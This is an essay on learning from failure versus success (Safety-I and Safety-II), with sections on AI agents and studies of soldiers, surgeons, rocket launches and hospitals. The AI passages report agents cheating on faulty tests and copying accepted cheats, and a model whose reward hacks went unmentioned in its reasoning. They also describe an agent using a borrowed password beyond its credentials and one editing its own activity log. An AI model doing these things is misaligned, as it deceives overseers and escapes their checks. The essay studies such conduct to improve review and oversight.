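The tanker's record really was good, but it came from a different system in a different setting, much like the Ariane 4 guidance unit's. Kroll and colleagues discuss the case in terms of incentives, because business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. A good record elsewhere is a convenient argument for a company in a hurry, because the evidence already exists.

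An AI company could easily make the same argument. Suppose one of its agents has read and summarised customers' files for six months without any trouble, and a manager cites that record in proposing to let it delete old files too. The record is good evidence about reading files, but it contains no information about what the agent would do with a delete command, because the agent never had one.

### When agents copy accepted work

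AI agents can also learn from a success that nobody has examined. Many companies let agents read earlier work in a shared code repository or memory so they can build on what went well. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test what happens when some of that work was done by cheating.

Each agent received one of the problems with a faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent could, for example, write code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

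In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

The label made a large difference. In another experiment, adding one line after the accepted cheat to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. But agents could also learn a working method from the record, which may explain why so many copied a cheat labelled as rejected.

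Once the software had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after an honest agent warned them, compared with 20 percent when the same cheat had no label. Cheating could also carry over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, while the figure was 32 percent for those whose record had been empty from the start. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

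Vaid's experiments are too narrow for the 94 percent figure to be a general rate for AI agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, although agents also cheated without a planted example. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80 percent of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. The problem may also be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

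The finding still matters for any company that wants to collect examples of good work for its agents. If passing an automated check is enough to get into the collection, some cheats will get in, and other agents may copy them. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

### What a reviewer has to see

A supporter of Safety-II could reply that everyone in these cases made the mistake of counting successes without asking how they came about, and that Safety-II tells people to ask. An investigator who asked how the agent updated the customer's record would soon find that the agent's own credentials did not allow this, and would then find the password. One who compared the 737 MAX with the tanker would have found the missing second sensor.

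This is a good reply, and one of Vaid's experiments supports it. An AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it ran on the same model as the agents that cheated. So a reviewer who examines the work can catch cheats that an automated test misses. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A company that discovers an unsound success probably needs to remove it from the examples, not just relabel it.

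The reply works only if the reviewer can see enough of the process. For an AI agent, she needs at least:

- A record of what the agent did, including failed attempts and the credentials it used. The agent must not be able to edit this record, as one of the three halted agents did.
- The limits that applied to the task, which somebody set before the work began. Without them she is likely to decide that whatever worked was acceptable, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings.
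- The reason no harm followed. A safeguard that blocked the password upload would be reassuring, but a website that happened to be down is not.
- Some idea of what would have happened under slightly different conditions.

This list leaves out the agent's own explanation because it may omit what matters most. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a reviewer with 997 quiet tasks will be tempted to read only that. A training run at Google shows the danger. Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

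According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

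If hacks increased in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more and more of the cheating went unmentioned.

Google's evidence also has limits. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the 26 percent is based on signs of hacking rather than confirmed cases. In a similar run with the model's reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. A model not trained this way may be more candid.

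Even at the end of the run, nearly two-thirds of the model's hacks still appeared in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning remains an easy way to find some of them. A reviewer learns much less from finding no admission than from finding one, and in that case she still has to look at what the agent did. Vaid likewise trusts the experiments that changed the labels more than the agents' written reasons, because written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour.

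Anthropic's researchers take a similar approach to transcripts of models behaving badly. They look at what the model seemed to believe and what else it could have done, and they treat its written reasoning with caution. They also examine nearby runs and reruns with some element removed (ablations) to see whether the behaviour changes. They want to distinguish a model that missed the harm from one that recognised it and went ahead, because the two need different safeguards.

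NASA could not launch *Challenger* twenty times at different temperatures, but an AI company can copy the customer's database into an isolated system and run the same task twenty times. In some runs it could label the password file as off limits, and in others make the password open a more sensitive database. If the agent uses the password every time, the original success was lucky. If it stops and asks for permission whenever the file carries a warning, the company may mainly need to label its files better. The main weakness of this method is that the agent may recognise the copy as a test and behave better than it would on the real task.

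## Experiments on whether people and organisations learn more from success or failure

A company that records exactly how its AI agents work still has to decide whether its reviewers will learn more from tasks that were halted or from tasks that ran without incident. Nobody has settled this for AI, but researchers have studied similar questions among soldiers, heart surgeons and organisations that launch rockets. Much of the debate rests on one experiment in the Israeli army.

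### Soldiers on a navigation course

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied 98 soldiers in an elite unit who were learning to navigate on foot. Each soldier memorised a route with about five points, then walked it alone for several hours without a map. Afterwards, an experienced commander reviewed the exercise with the soldier for about 15 minutes. The commanders customarily asked about failures, such as why the soldier had not reached a point.

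In the second week of the course, one company continued this way. In the other, the commanders also asked about decisions that had worked, and each soldier finished by naming three things to improve or keep. Scores depended almost entirely on how many points a soldier reached and how fast.

| Company | First exercise | Second | Third | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed failures only | 54.4 | 65.7 | 71.3 | 16.9 |
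| Reviewed failures and successes | 46.4 | 63.9 | 76.4 | 30.0 |

The company that reviewed both successes and failures improved faster, although Ellis and Davidi found no overall difference between the companies' scores. They analysed 76 scores and reported a p value of .05 for the difference in improvement, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the kind of review had no effect. The test statistic they report corresponds to a p value of about .055, slightly above the usual .05 threshold.

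The company that improved faster also started lower, so some of its gain may be ordinary catching up. Ellis and Davidi reply that it overtook the other company, but it finished only five points ahead. The standard deviation of soldiers' scores on the last exercise was 19 points in one company and 26 in the other, and with so few soldiers, that lead could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the army did not let the researchers assign soldiers individually. They had to compare two whole companies, which trained a week apart, each with three commanders running its reviews. Better commanders or weather, rather than a better kind of review, could have produced the result. Davidi, who knew what the study was meant to show, also sat in on every review.

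The researchers interviewed ten soldiers from each company about one success and one failure. Before the change, soldiers gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, those who had reviewed both successes and failures gave more than seven causes for a success, while the others still gave four. This may show deeper understanding, but soldiers who have spent a week answering questions about their successes will have more to say about them anyway.

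The more interesting finding is that the average number of causes they gave for a failure rose from 7.1 to 9.2, even though they had spent part of each review on successes. Reviews averaged 14.6 minutes in this company and 13.9 in the other, so most of the time for successes must have come out of the time for failures. The experiment is therefore a better test of moving review time from failures to successes than of adding time for successes.

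Ellis and Davidi's experiment cannot test whether learning from success should replace failure analysis. They wanted one group to review only successes and another to have no review, but the army refused both.

### Looking for mistakes in successful work

In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Ellis, Mendel and Nir, people who had just succeeded or failed reviewed only their correct actions, only their mistakes, or both. A comparison group had no review. *Systematic reflection* (Ellis, Carette and colleagues, 2014) reports that after a failure, every kind of review helped, and reviewing both helped most. After a success, people improved most if they reviewed only their mistakes. Ellis and colleagues suggest that people who have just succeeded feel safe discussing their errors, while people who have just failed also need to hear what they did well.

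Reviewing only correct actions was not the best choice in either case, which counts against the replacement claim. But the successful participants did learn from reviewing their work, so the experiment doesn't support ignoring successes either. A Safety-II reviewer at the invented AI company would be right to open some of the 997 quiet tasks. She might learn most by asking a Safety-I question about them: what did the agent get wrong? She would find the borrowed password sooner that way than by asking what had made the task go well.

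The evidence for reviewing work at all is much stronger than the evidence for reviewing it in a particular way. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2022) cites two meta-analyses. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) found that reviews improved performance by 25 percent compared with control conditions. Keiser and Arthur (2020) found an improvement of 0.79 standard deviations, which researchers generally consider close to large.

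These averages do not show whether it is better to review successes or failures, and many reviews cover both. Muñoz and colleagues, for example, asked participants which actions had helped them and which had held them back. For Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, a review must involve some thinking by the people who did the work. They exclude sessions in which a coach simply tells those people how to improve, so their result is not evidence that emailing staff an incident summary would help.

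It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Muñoz and colleagues trained 84 students on a computer simulation of escaping from a burning building. Some had a ten-minute review after each practice session, and the others read unrelated passages. When the students returned about 12 weeks later, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much skill they had lost or how quickly they recovered it. The sample was small, and an earlier trial with anaesthetists had found a gain of 3.5 percent six to nine months after training. At an AI company, though, an engineer could easily go more than 12 weeks between serious incidents.

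### Why people ignore their own failures

*Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies, with 1,674 participants, in which people learned less from failure than from success. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, and the researchers then told them whether they were right or wrong. Either response revealed the correct answer, since there were only two options, yet participants who had been told they were wrong did worse on a later test.

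The researchers argue that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. Chicago Booth's *Is learning from your mistakes a myth?* describes a supporting experiment in which participants who watched somebody else answer learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022), in *You Think Failure is Hard?*, add that the information in a failure is harder to extract, although often high in quality.

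*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points to a flaw in the main task. In the first round, participants guess which of two symbols means an animal. In the second, they say which means a lifeless object. A participant who ignores the feedback and still believes her first guess will choose the other symbol, which is right only if her first guess was right. People who learned nothing will therefore score well after success and badly after failure. In an extreme case, if 40 percent of each group learned from the feedback and everyone else stuck to their first guess, the success group would score 100 percent and the failure group 40 percent.

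The result is reliable, whatever explains it. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, reproduced it in two experiments with 260 people each, and *Learning from failure* (2024) reports three more successful replications. But Keith and colleagues also found that the effect depends on whether payment is framed as a gain or a loss. When participants expected to earn 50 cents for each correct answer, those told they had succeeded did better by 1.23 standard deviations. When participants began with $2 and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer, the gap fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant, although the payments were the same.

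In the second experiment, showing participants the correct answer reduced the gap from 0.71 to 0.31 standard deviations, but this reduction was not statistically significant (p = .084), so it is weaker evidence.

An engineer whose agent has deleted a customer's orders has more to lose than someone guessing the meaning of invented symbols for a small payment, and a colleague will probably tell him what he should have done. Both differences should make the failure harder to ignore.

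### Heart surgeons and rocket launches

Surgeons may not learn much from their failures, even though they have a great deal to lose when they fail. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts through 6,516 operations as they learned a new kind of heart bypass, performed without stopping the heart. KC and colleagues counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, and they adjusted for the patients' ages and illnesses.

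According to their estimates, each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients raised the next patient's odds of dying by about 19 percent, while each earlier success lowered them by about 0.7 percent. Each death among colleagues' patients at the same hospital seemed to lower the odds by about 3.5 percent, although this result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Colleagues' successes had no detectable effect.

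KC and colleagues suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on mistakes, so they look for lessons only in other people's failures, but the data do not record what the surgeons thought. Some surgeons may also have begun to take patients who were sicker in ways the hospital records missed. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's earlier failures and the measured risk of his patients, but they accept that they cannot rule out a link with unmeasured risk.

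Failure harmed surgeons' later results less when they had more past successes. The estimates in the paper imply that a surgeon needed about 276 successful operations before another patient's death no longer worsened his later results. The surgeons in the study performed an average of only 92 of these operations each.

In *Giving up learning from failures?*, Lee and Park (2024) are less pessimistic. They studied 307 heart surgeons in California between 2003 and 2018 and found that surgeons learned from their own failures, but only up to a threshold. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the threshold was higher for surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn.

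The best-known study of organisations found that they learn more from failure than from success. Madsen and Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 rocket launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations retained 89 percent of what they learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they learned from successes.

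Their example is NASA's response to two shuttle flights. A piece of insulating foam broke off *Atlantis* during a launch in 2002, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated only briefly. The next year, foam broke off *Columbia*, which was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. This time investigators recommended 29 changes.

NASA learned little from *Atlantis*, though it could have learned a lot. If organisations usually learn less from success, the reason may be that they hardly study it, as Safety-II's supporters complain. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the researchers found little significant learning from success but did not rule it out in other settings. It also reports Desai's advice to analyse small failures and near misses before a major failure occurs.

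The surgical and rocket studies could both be right. KC and colleagues point out that when one person fails, others in the organisation may learn from it even if that person does not. They speculate that some launch organisations improved because they dismissed the managers responsible for failures and kept others who had learned by watching.

### How random data can look like learning

Organisations are probably not as good at learning from failure as the rocket study suggests. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame, and they usually said 2 to 5 percent. But they said 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. People who expect blame tend to keep quiet about failures, so their organisations don't learn from them.

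Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, offer one explanation for the conflict. They found that a common statistical method produces evidence of learning from failure even when nobody has learned anything. Researchers using this method, Madsen and Desai among them, fit an equation of roughly this form:

chance of failure now = *a* + *b* × (successes so far) + *c* × (failures so far)

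If *c* is negative, they conclude that past failures make new ones less likely. Bennett and Snyder tried the method on 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. In their example, six failed. According to the equation, each past failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, and each past success raised it by 0.014 points. Both results were statistically significant but absurd, since a 1 percent chance cannot fall by 3.1 points.

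The reason becomes clear if we sort the attempts by how many failures came before them. Here is an invented sequence with ten failures, the average number for 1,000 attempts at 1 percent:

| Failures so far | Attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–90 | 89 successes, then a failure |
| 1 | 91–210 | 119 successes, then a failure |
| 2 | 211–380 | 169 successes, then a failure |
| … | … | … |
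| 10 | 941–1,000 | 60 successes |

Each failure raises the count by one, so the next attempt belongs to the next group. Every group except the last must therefore end in a failure, and no group can contain an attempt after its first failure.

Within each of these groups, the number of successes so far keeps rising, and the failure comes when that number is highest. Successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, and *b* comes out positive. But the real failure rate is no higher at the end of the 1,000 attempts than at the beginning, so a positive *b* alone would predict too many failures as successes accumulate. A negative *c* corrects for this, and researchers then mistake it for evidence of learning.

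This reasoning holds exactly if the analysis gives each group its own starting level. The usual equation instead assumes that every failure has the same effect, but Bennett and Snyder found the same pattern when they ran that equation on 1,000 random data sets.

The second problem is that the usual significance test does not work here, because a running total of random failures is a random walk. Every stroke of good or bad luck stays in the total, so the total can drift far from its expected path. The test is designed to give false positives 5 percent of the time, but it gives them far more often when the equation includes a random walk.

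Bennett and Snyder write that false positives occur "closer to half the time", but also that a finding of zero would occur less than 1 percent of the time. These statements seem contradictory because the second suggests a false-positive rate of about 99 percent, but both can be true if the second refers only to estimates of exactly zero.

Some algebra supports this reading. Past successes and failures always add up to the number of past attempts, which makes the equation equivalent to the Dickey-Fuller test with a time trend, a well-known test for random walks. Based on that test's known distribution, roughly 60 percent of large random data sets should appear to show significantly more learning from failure than from success, so "more than half" is a reasonable summary of how often the method misleads. Fewer than 1 percent should show no difference or the opposite.

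The earlier studies used other controls that may reduce the problem, so Bennett and Snyder do not say that those studies are wrong. Madsen and Desai, for instance, accounted for organisations forgetting what they had learned. But their main result has the pattern that random data would produce, so it is weak evidence that failure teaches more.

The study of Massachusetts surgeons also used running totals, but it found that a surgeon's own failures made later results worse and successes made them better. This is the opposite of the false pattern, so the problem cannot explain the result and may have hidden part of it. The finding about colleagues' failures is less exposed to this problem, because a death among a surgeon's own patients does not add to the count of colleagues' failures. Lee and Park also relate surgeons' results to their accumulated failures, so their analysis would be worth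 running on random data too.

### Liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder then analysed records of 111,719 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day, which happened in about 1.1 percent of cases. For centres that opened during this period, the standard method gave highly significant evidence that past deaths reduced later ones. But when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent effect was twice as large.

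They instead count only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. Leaving out successes removes the mechanical link between the two totals, and fixing the number of attempts keeps the count from drifting. They first tested this method on simulated data. It found no learning in random data and recovered the right amount when they built learning into the data.

The real data contained no direct evidence of learning from failure. When a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next transplant patient at the same centre was 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day. A temporary problem at the centre, such as a shortage of experienced staff, could explain this. Deaths further back in the previous ten transplants had no clear association with the next patient's risk.

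However, this method can detect only fairly quick learning. Transplants at a centre were almost nine days apart on average, so ten of them took about three months. If a hospital spent six months investigating a death and then changed its procedures, the benefit would come too late to show up. The researchers also did not use this method to look for learning from success, so the result is not evidence for Safety-II.

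### What carries over to AI organisations

In all these studies, people could find out fairly soon whether they had succeeded, such as whether the soldier reached the point, the rocket reached orbit or the patient lived. AI engineers often get equally clear feedback on whether an agent finished a task, but not on whether it worked safely. The results therefore apply best to skills with a known right answer, such as finding a flaw planted in an agent's code. The studies also measured performance rather than accident rates, which are the proper measure of a workplace safety programme.

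The most useful lesson is probably that the person responsible for a failure should not be the only one to study it. The surgeons seemed to learn more from colleagues' failures than from their own, and participants in the Chicago experiment had no trouble learning from a stranger's. The evidence is modest, but involving someone else takes little effort. For example, an engineer who gave an agent too much access to the live database could go through the incident with a colleague who sets up the same kind of access.

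None of this is evidence about how AI agents respond to records of their own failures. There is little reason to expect an agent to ignore those records to protect its self-esteem. Many of Vaid's agents read about a rejected cheat and then copied it, which is almost the opposite problem.

AI companies could also easily repeat the statistical mistake. They log thousands of tasks, few of which are halted, and a safety team will naturally want to show that its incident reviews work. If the team relates the chance of a halt to the running totals of halted and completed tasks, it will probably find that the company learns from halts, even if nobody reads the reviews. A simple check is to shuffle the outcomes at random and rerun the analysis. If the apparent learning remains, it is an artifact of the method.

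A company could run the experiment that the Israeli army refused. It could randomly assign individual reviewers to study halted tasks, quiet tasks, both or neither, with equal study time for the first three groups. All the reviewers would then look for planted flaws in a new set of tasks. If those who had studied only quiet tasks found the most flaws, that would be the first good evidence for replacing failure analysis with learning from success, at least for the kinds of flaws that people think to plant.

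## Whether learning from success has made workplaces safer

The soldier and launch studies measured performance, but a safety programme has to reduce harm. Healthcare is a good place to look for evidence that learning from success reduces harm, because hospitals already record deaths, infections and other harm.

Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, searched eight databases in February 2023 for tools that help healthcare staff learn from successful work. They screened 5,298 records and included 22 articles, which describe 16 tools. Five articles propose a tool without testing it. Most of the other 17 describe how staff used a tool and what they thought of it. Only three used objective measures, and one of those counted incident reports rather than harm.

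Staff usually liked the tools. In one survey, 93 percent of respondents agreed that reporting excellent work can improve morale, and 87 percent agreed that it can improve care. A hospital might reasonably adopt a tool to improve morale, but these answers are opinions about what the tool can do and don't show that harm fell.

The tool closest to Safety-II's interest in everyday work, short afternoon conversations among staff in a Swedish newborn intensive care unit, did rather badly. Staff discussed questions such as "How have you succeeded today?", but most comparisons found no change in safety culture. They found it hard to learn from situations they had already resolved because they took their own solutions for granted. An engineer who always makes a backup before handing a job to an AI agent might not think to mention it either.

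The review leaves out some well-known methods because other reviews cover them. One is positive deviance, the study of people or teams who do unusually well. The review gives a fair picture of the tools that Safety-II has inspired, but these omissions make it an incomplete record of learning from success in healthcare.

### How Learning from Excellence works

The tool that researchers have studied most is Learning from Excellence, which staff at Birmingham Children's Hospital in England created in 2014. Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture*, describe how a Norwegian ward for patients recovering from anaesthesia used it:

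1. A nurse who sees a colleague do something excellent scans a code on a poster and fills in a short form. It asks who did what, what others can learn from it, and how to make it happen more often.
2. The nurse manager forwards the report to the colleague by text message.
3. A small team meets for an hour every other week and chooses two reports to explore.
4. A nurse talks for about five minutes with the people involved about what was excellent and what would help it happen again.
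5. The team displays the reports in the break room and turns a few of them into improvement projects. One project led to compulsory meetings about the sickest patients before ward rounds.

The first two steps are praise, and most of the learning has to come from the other three. The tool also depends on somebody noticing excellent work, so it suits exceptional performance and good recoveries better than the uneventful work that is Safety-II's main focus. For example, people are unlikely to nominate a secretary for a check that she makes every day.

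### Antibiotic use in Birmingham

*Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship in a Pediatric Intensive Care* (Jones, Isaac and colleagues, 2019) describes using the tool to reduce antimicrobial use in the Birmingham hospital's intensive care unit, because heavy use encourages resistant infections. Over six months in 2017, the project team filed 554 reports praising staff who had written a prescription to a "gold standard" or given a new antibiotic promptly. The team also held 76 short interviews about how staff had done this.

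Antimicrobial use was 6.5 percent lower than in the same months of 2016, at 2.01 doses per occupied bed per day compared with 2.15. Use of meropenem, an antibiotic that kills a wide range of bacteria, was 17.6 percent lower. The rate of infections caught in care did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the reduction had harmed patients.

The study had no control group. It compared one unit over two six-month periods, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. England's health service was also requiring hospitals to reduce antimicrobial use every year, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Without figures for several earlier years, nobody can tell whether a 6.5 percent fall is more than ordinary variation.

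The results for individual habits are mixed too. Gold-standard prescribing rose from 46 to 73 percent, as the team had hoped, but written daily reviews of patients' antibiotics also rose, from 36 to 66 percent, even though the team was not praising anyone for those. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have changed their behaviour because they knew someone was watching, or because the project made everyone think more about antibiotics. A campaign that criticised bad prescriptions could have had the same effects.

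The project's connection to Safety-II is also debatable. The unit had been using Learning from Excellence since 2014, so the comparison shows at most what a targeted campaign added. The team mainly praised people for meeting a standard it had set in advance, which is closer to rewarding compliance than to finding out how people adapt. The interviews produced some ideas for improvement, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of the praise.

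### Cardiac arrests in Wishaw

The result closest to real outcome evidence comes from an acute medical unit at Wishaw General Hospital in Scotland. McGregor, Chohan and O'Reilly (2017), in *Collaborative approach to reducing cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit*, report that cardiac arrests fell from 4.3 to 1.1 for every 1,000 patients who were discharged or died, a reduction of about three-quarters. (The 2025 review misprints the first figure as 4.3 per 100, which would make the reduction 97 percent.)

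Safety-II inspired one part of the project, called Save of the Month. The team chose a patient whose care had gone very well, displayed the story in the staff room and discussed why the care had worked. The discussions led to some of the changes that the unit later tested, but the team collected no data on this.

Other changes came from studying failures. A review of case notes showed that low blood oxygen was the sign of deterioration that staff missed most often. The team then watched staff at work and found that clinicians wrote each patient's target oxygen level in any of four places, but the support workers who measured oxygen looked in only one. Once everybody used the same chart, recognition of low oxygen improved from 60 to 90 percent. The unit also introduced fixed times for checking patients, a checklist for low oxygen and a daily safety meeting. McGregor and colleagues say they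 cannot tell which change made the biggest difference.

They did not record decisions about resuscitation either. A cardiac arrest counted only if the resuscitation team attended and someone gave chest compressions or a shock. If more dying patients had agreed with their doctors not to attempt resuscitation, the recorded rate of cardiac arrests would have fallen without anyone living longer.

The study also compares an early part of the project with a later one. The project ran from July 2014 to June 2016, but the "baseline" period ran from October 2014 to February 2016, when much of the work was already under way. If the team chose the dividing date because the rate fell then, the improvement will look larger than it was.

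The unit's share of the hospital's cardiac arrests also fell, from 26 to 11 percent, so a hospital-wide change is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the other wards in the same programme saw no such improvement. A unit can also apparently reduce cardiac arrests without a Save of the Month, since McGregor and colleagues cite earlier reductions elsewhere, including one in the health board that runs Stirling Royal Infirmary. *Reducing cardiac arrests in the acute admissions unit* (Beckett, Inglis and colleagues, 2013) describes the Stirling project, which combined a structured response to deteriorating patients with analysis of adverse events and better end-of-life decisions.

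### Later studies

The Norwegian study appeared three years after the review's search and has a better design than most studies in the review. It compared the recovery ward, which introduced Learning from Excellence in November 2022, with an intensive care unit in the same hospital that did not use the tool. Staff in both units answered an annual survey, twice before the introduction and twice afterwards. After allowing for changes in the intensive care unit, the researchers found no significant effect on work engagement, teamwork, working conditions or safety climate, which here includes whether staff feel able to report and discuss errors.

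The paper's title says "no effect", but its data show only that the researchers did not find one. About 90 percent of the ward's answers on safety climate were already positive, which left little room for improvement. The published estimates are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The true range is probably wider, because the analysis appears to treat one person's answers to six questions as answers from six people. The intensive care unit also hired more staff during the study, which may have improved its scores and hidden a benefit in the ward. The researchers did not measure harm to patients.

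The study is still a good reason to be careful with enthusiastic reports. *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit* describes focus groups in the same ward, where nurses said the tool made them feel happy, energised and more confident. Some also worried about colleagues who never received a report. Birkeli and colleagues cite a review of similar programmes in which 12 of 14 qualitative outcomes looked positive, but only 7 of 40 quantitative outcomes improved significantly. Much of the evidence for Safety-II tools is qualitative.

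Another recent study better shows what Safety-II has to offer. In *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, Roos, Zwaan and colleagues (2025) followed 40 patients through an emergency department in The Hague and looked for differences in how doctors and nurses did the same job. In one round of observations, some patients waited hours to have blood taken. In the two fastest cases, a nurse took it during triage, the first assessment on arrival. The department made this its normal practice, along with four other changes, and staff followed the new practices in 67 to 100 percent of the cases observed afterwards.

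No error had to happen first, and an incident report would probably never have mentioned the two quick cases. The study shows that staff adopted the changes, but it doesn't establish that patients received better diagnoses. The researchers had follow-up information on only 20 of the 40 patients, far too few to detect a change in diagnostic errors.

### Why Safety-II is hard to test

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, argues that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether any of the claims behind Safety-II and related approaches are valid, or whether the approaches reduce accidents and injuries. He objects that safety regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand have adopted them anyway. Taken literally, his claim about the evidence was a little too strong, because the Birmingham and Wishaw studies had already passed peer review. But neither study isolates the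 effect of learning from success or measures workplace injuries, which are Cooper's subject. The milder claim that nobody has yet shown these approaches to reduce harm seems right.

Cooper also objects that the approaches have no practical methods of their own for improving safety. This objection holds up less well now because most of the 16 tools in the 2025 review are recent, though their existence doesn't show that they work.

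Verhagen and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to Safety-II, explain why evidence has been slow to appear. Much of the research describes everyday work in great detail but goes no further. A common method maps how variation in one task affects others but gives little guidance on what to change. Its instructions refer to "dampening" variation that is getting out of control, and the obvious way to do that is to constrain people, which Safety-II was meant to avoid. Regulators also expect hospitals to spend their investigation time on adverse events.

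A deeper disagreement concerns what to measure. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by accident rates, since Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed. They suggest assessing an organisation's abilities to learn and respond, much as teachers assess a trainee's competence. These measures could be useful in the interim. But a hospital that became better at learning and responding while harming as many patients as before would not be safer in the sense that matters to patients. Accident rates are a poor measure over short periods, but a programme meant to improve safety must eventually be judged by them.

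Verhagen and colleagues also point to established successes that Safety-II might help to explain. The Michigan Keystone project, for example, used a programme that included a checklist to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters. Local teams had to adapt the checklist, which looks like a pure Safety-I tool, to the way they really worked. This is a plausible explanation for the project's success, but it is weak evidence for Safety-II because a supporter of Safety-I can explain the same result equally well.

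### Failure analysis by the same standard

The evidence for failure analysis in healthcare is also thin. Carson-Stevens and colleagues defend the method but concede that, despite major investment in patient safety, relatively few evaluations show convincing reductions in harm. In their review, Birkeli and colleagues write that most incident reporting systems do not help people learn and therefore do not improve safety.

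Poor investigations are part of the reason. One study in the review examined a London health trust's reports on "never events", which are serious, preventable errors that should never happen. Even the best reports earned only slightly more than half the available marks. The researchers found 144 places where the work did not match what staff needed or what policy assumed, and the reports proposed no action for nearly half of them. This is evidence that hospitals often do failure analysis badly, but it doesn't show how much a good investigation would achieve.

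The PINCER medication trial, which grew out of such research, shows that studying failures can lead to a remedy that works. Researchers tested the remedy in general practices, and the health service then began to introduce it much more widely. The trial is much stronger evidence than the Birmingham or Wishaw study because random assignment rules out most alternative explanations.

However, PINCER tested the remedy, not the research that inspired it, and somebody could in principle have reached the same remedy by watching careful pharmacists at work. *Delivering exceptionally safe transitions of care to older people* describes how researchers in the north of England took a similar approach to hospital discharge. They used readmission records from 151 general practices and 85 hospital specialties to identify high performers, then asked the staff how they succeeded. The study was part of a programme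 to develop an intervention for safer discharge, and such an intervention still needs a trial, whether it comes from studying success or failure.

Incident reports are probably most useful for identifying problems to work on. In England, they showed that about a third of hospital deaths related to patient safety involved poor care of patients whose condition was getting worse, the problem the Wishaw team worked on. Carson-Stevens and colleagues also describe an organisation in Wales that analysed its reports of errors with blood-thinning medicine. There were fewer delayed discharges and cases of hospital-acquired pneumonia in the project that followed, but, as with the Wishaw project, other changes may have contributed.

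### What thin evidence means for the choice

Serious harm is rare, which makes any safety programme hard to evaluate. Suppose an AI company's agents cause serious harm in one task in 10,000, and a new kind of review would reduce this by a quarter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance threshold, the company would have to compare about 2.2 million tasks under the new reviews with 2.2 million under the old ones. At 1,000 tasks a day, this would take 12 years.

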